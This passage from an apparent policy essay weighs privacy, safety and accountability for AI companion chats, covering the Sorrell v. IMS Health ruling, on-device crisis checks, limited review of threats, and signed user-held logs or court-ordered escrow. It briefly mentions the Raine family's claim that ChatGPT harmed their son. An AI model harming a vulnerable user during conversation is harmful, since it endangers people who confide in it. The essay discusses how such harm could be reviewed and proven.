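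In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down on free speech grounds a Vermont law that restricted the sale and marketing use of data about doctors' prescriptions. The law singled out marketing while allowing many other uses. A company could make a similar argument against a rule that banned advertising based on intimate chats but allowed other uses of them.

The Court suggested that it might have ruled differently on a broader privacy law, such as HIPAA, that allows disclosure only in a few justified circumstances. Limits on companion data would therefore be legally safer if they covered nearly all secondary uses. New York's rule is more open to challenge because it restricts what a companion may talk about with a minor. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat Character.AI's output as speech, but higher courts may disagree.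 Privacy also protects speech, since people who fear exposure may not ask about abuse or addiction.

**Safety.** A provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in, as Christakis acknowledges. For suicide risk, software can address much of this problem by checking messages inside the protected environment and showing the user a helpline without telling anyone. Private Safety Processing suggests that such checks could also span several conversations. A business that gets an alert can investigate it in its own records, but a consumer in crisis has no security department to do this, so a companion would need to alert someone else, such as a trusted contact the user had chosen.

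Threats to other people are harder to handle. Most alerts would be false, so nobody should send police to a user's home without first reading the conversation. Meta cannot read Incognito Chat conversations, whereas Sealed Mode allows review in exceptional cases. A service used for long, private relationships should probably allow it too, releasing only the relevant passage to a reviewer and recording the release. Complete secrecy is harder to justify for a companion that may talk to someone for months as he plans an attack than for a single disposable chat. However, allowing review reduces confidentiality, and attackers or governments might try to expand the access it creates.

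Disappearing chats could protect a company from its own users by depriving injured users of evidence. Adam Raine's parents relied on his conversations to argue that ChatGPT had harmed him. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the problem of who can scrutinise an AI system when even the company cannot see what people asked.

The user can hold the evidence instead of the provider. Apple already lets people export a log of the requests their devices send to its servers. A companion could save a full copy of each conversation on the user's device and digitally sign each reply, so that a court could tell whether anyone had altered it. The user could name a relative to receive the key to this copy if she died. The provider could keep records of which model it ran and how that model performed in safety tests, without keeping anyone's chats.

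This would not always help the family of a child who had deleted everything or never shared a key. When a conversation triggers a serious alert, a law could require the provider to keep an encrypted copy for a fixed period. An independent body would hold the key and release it only under a court order. Hackers would have a reason to attack that body, so the requirement should not cover every conversation a child has.
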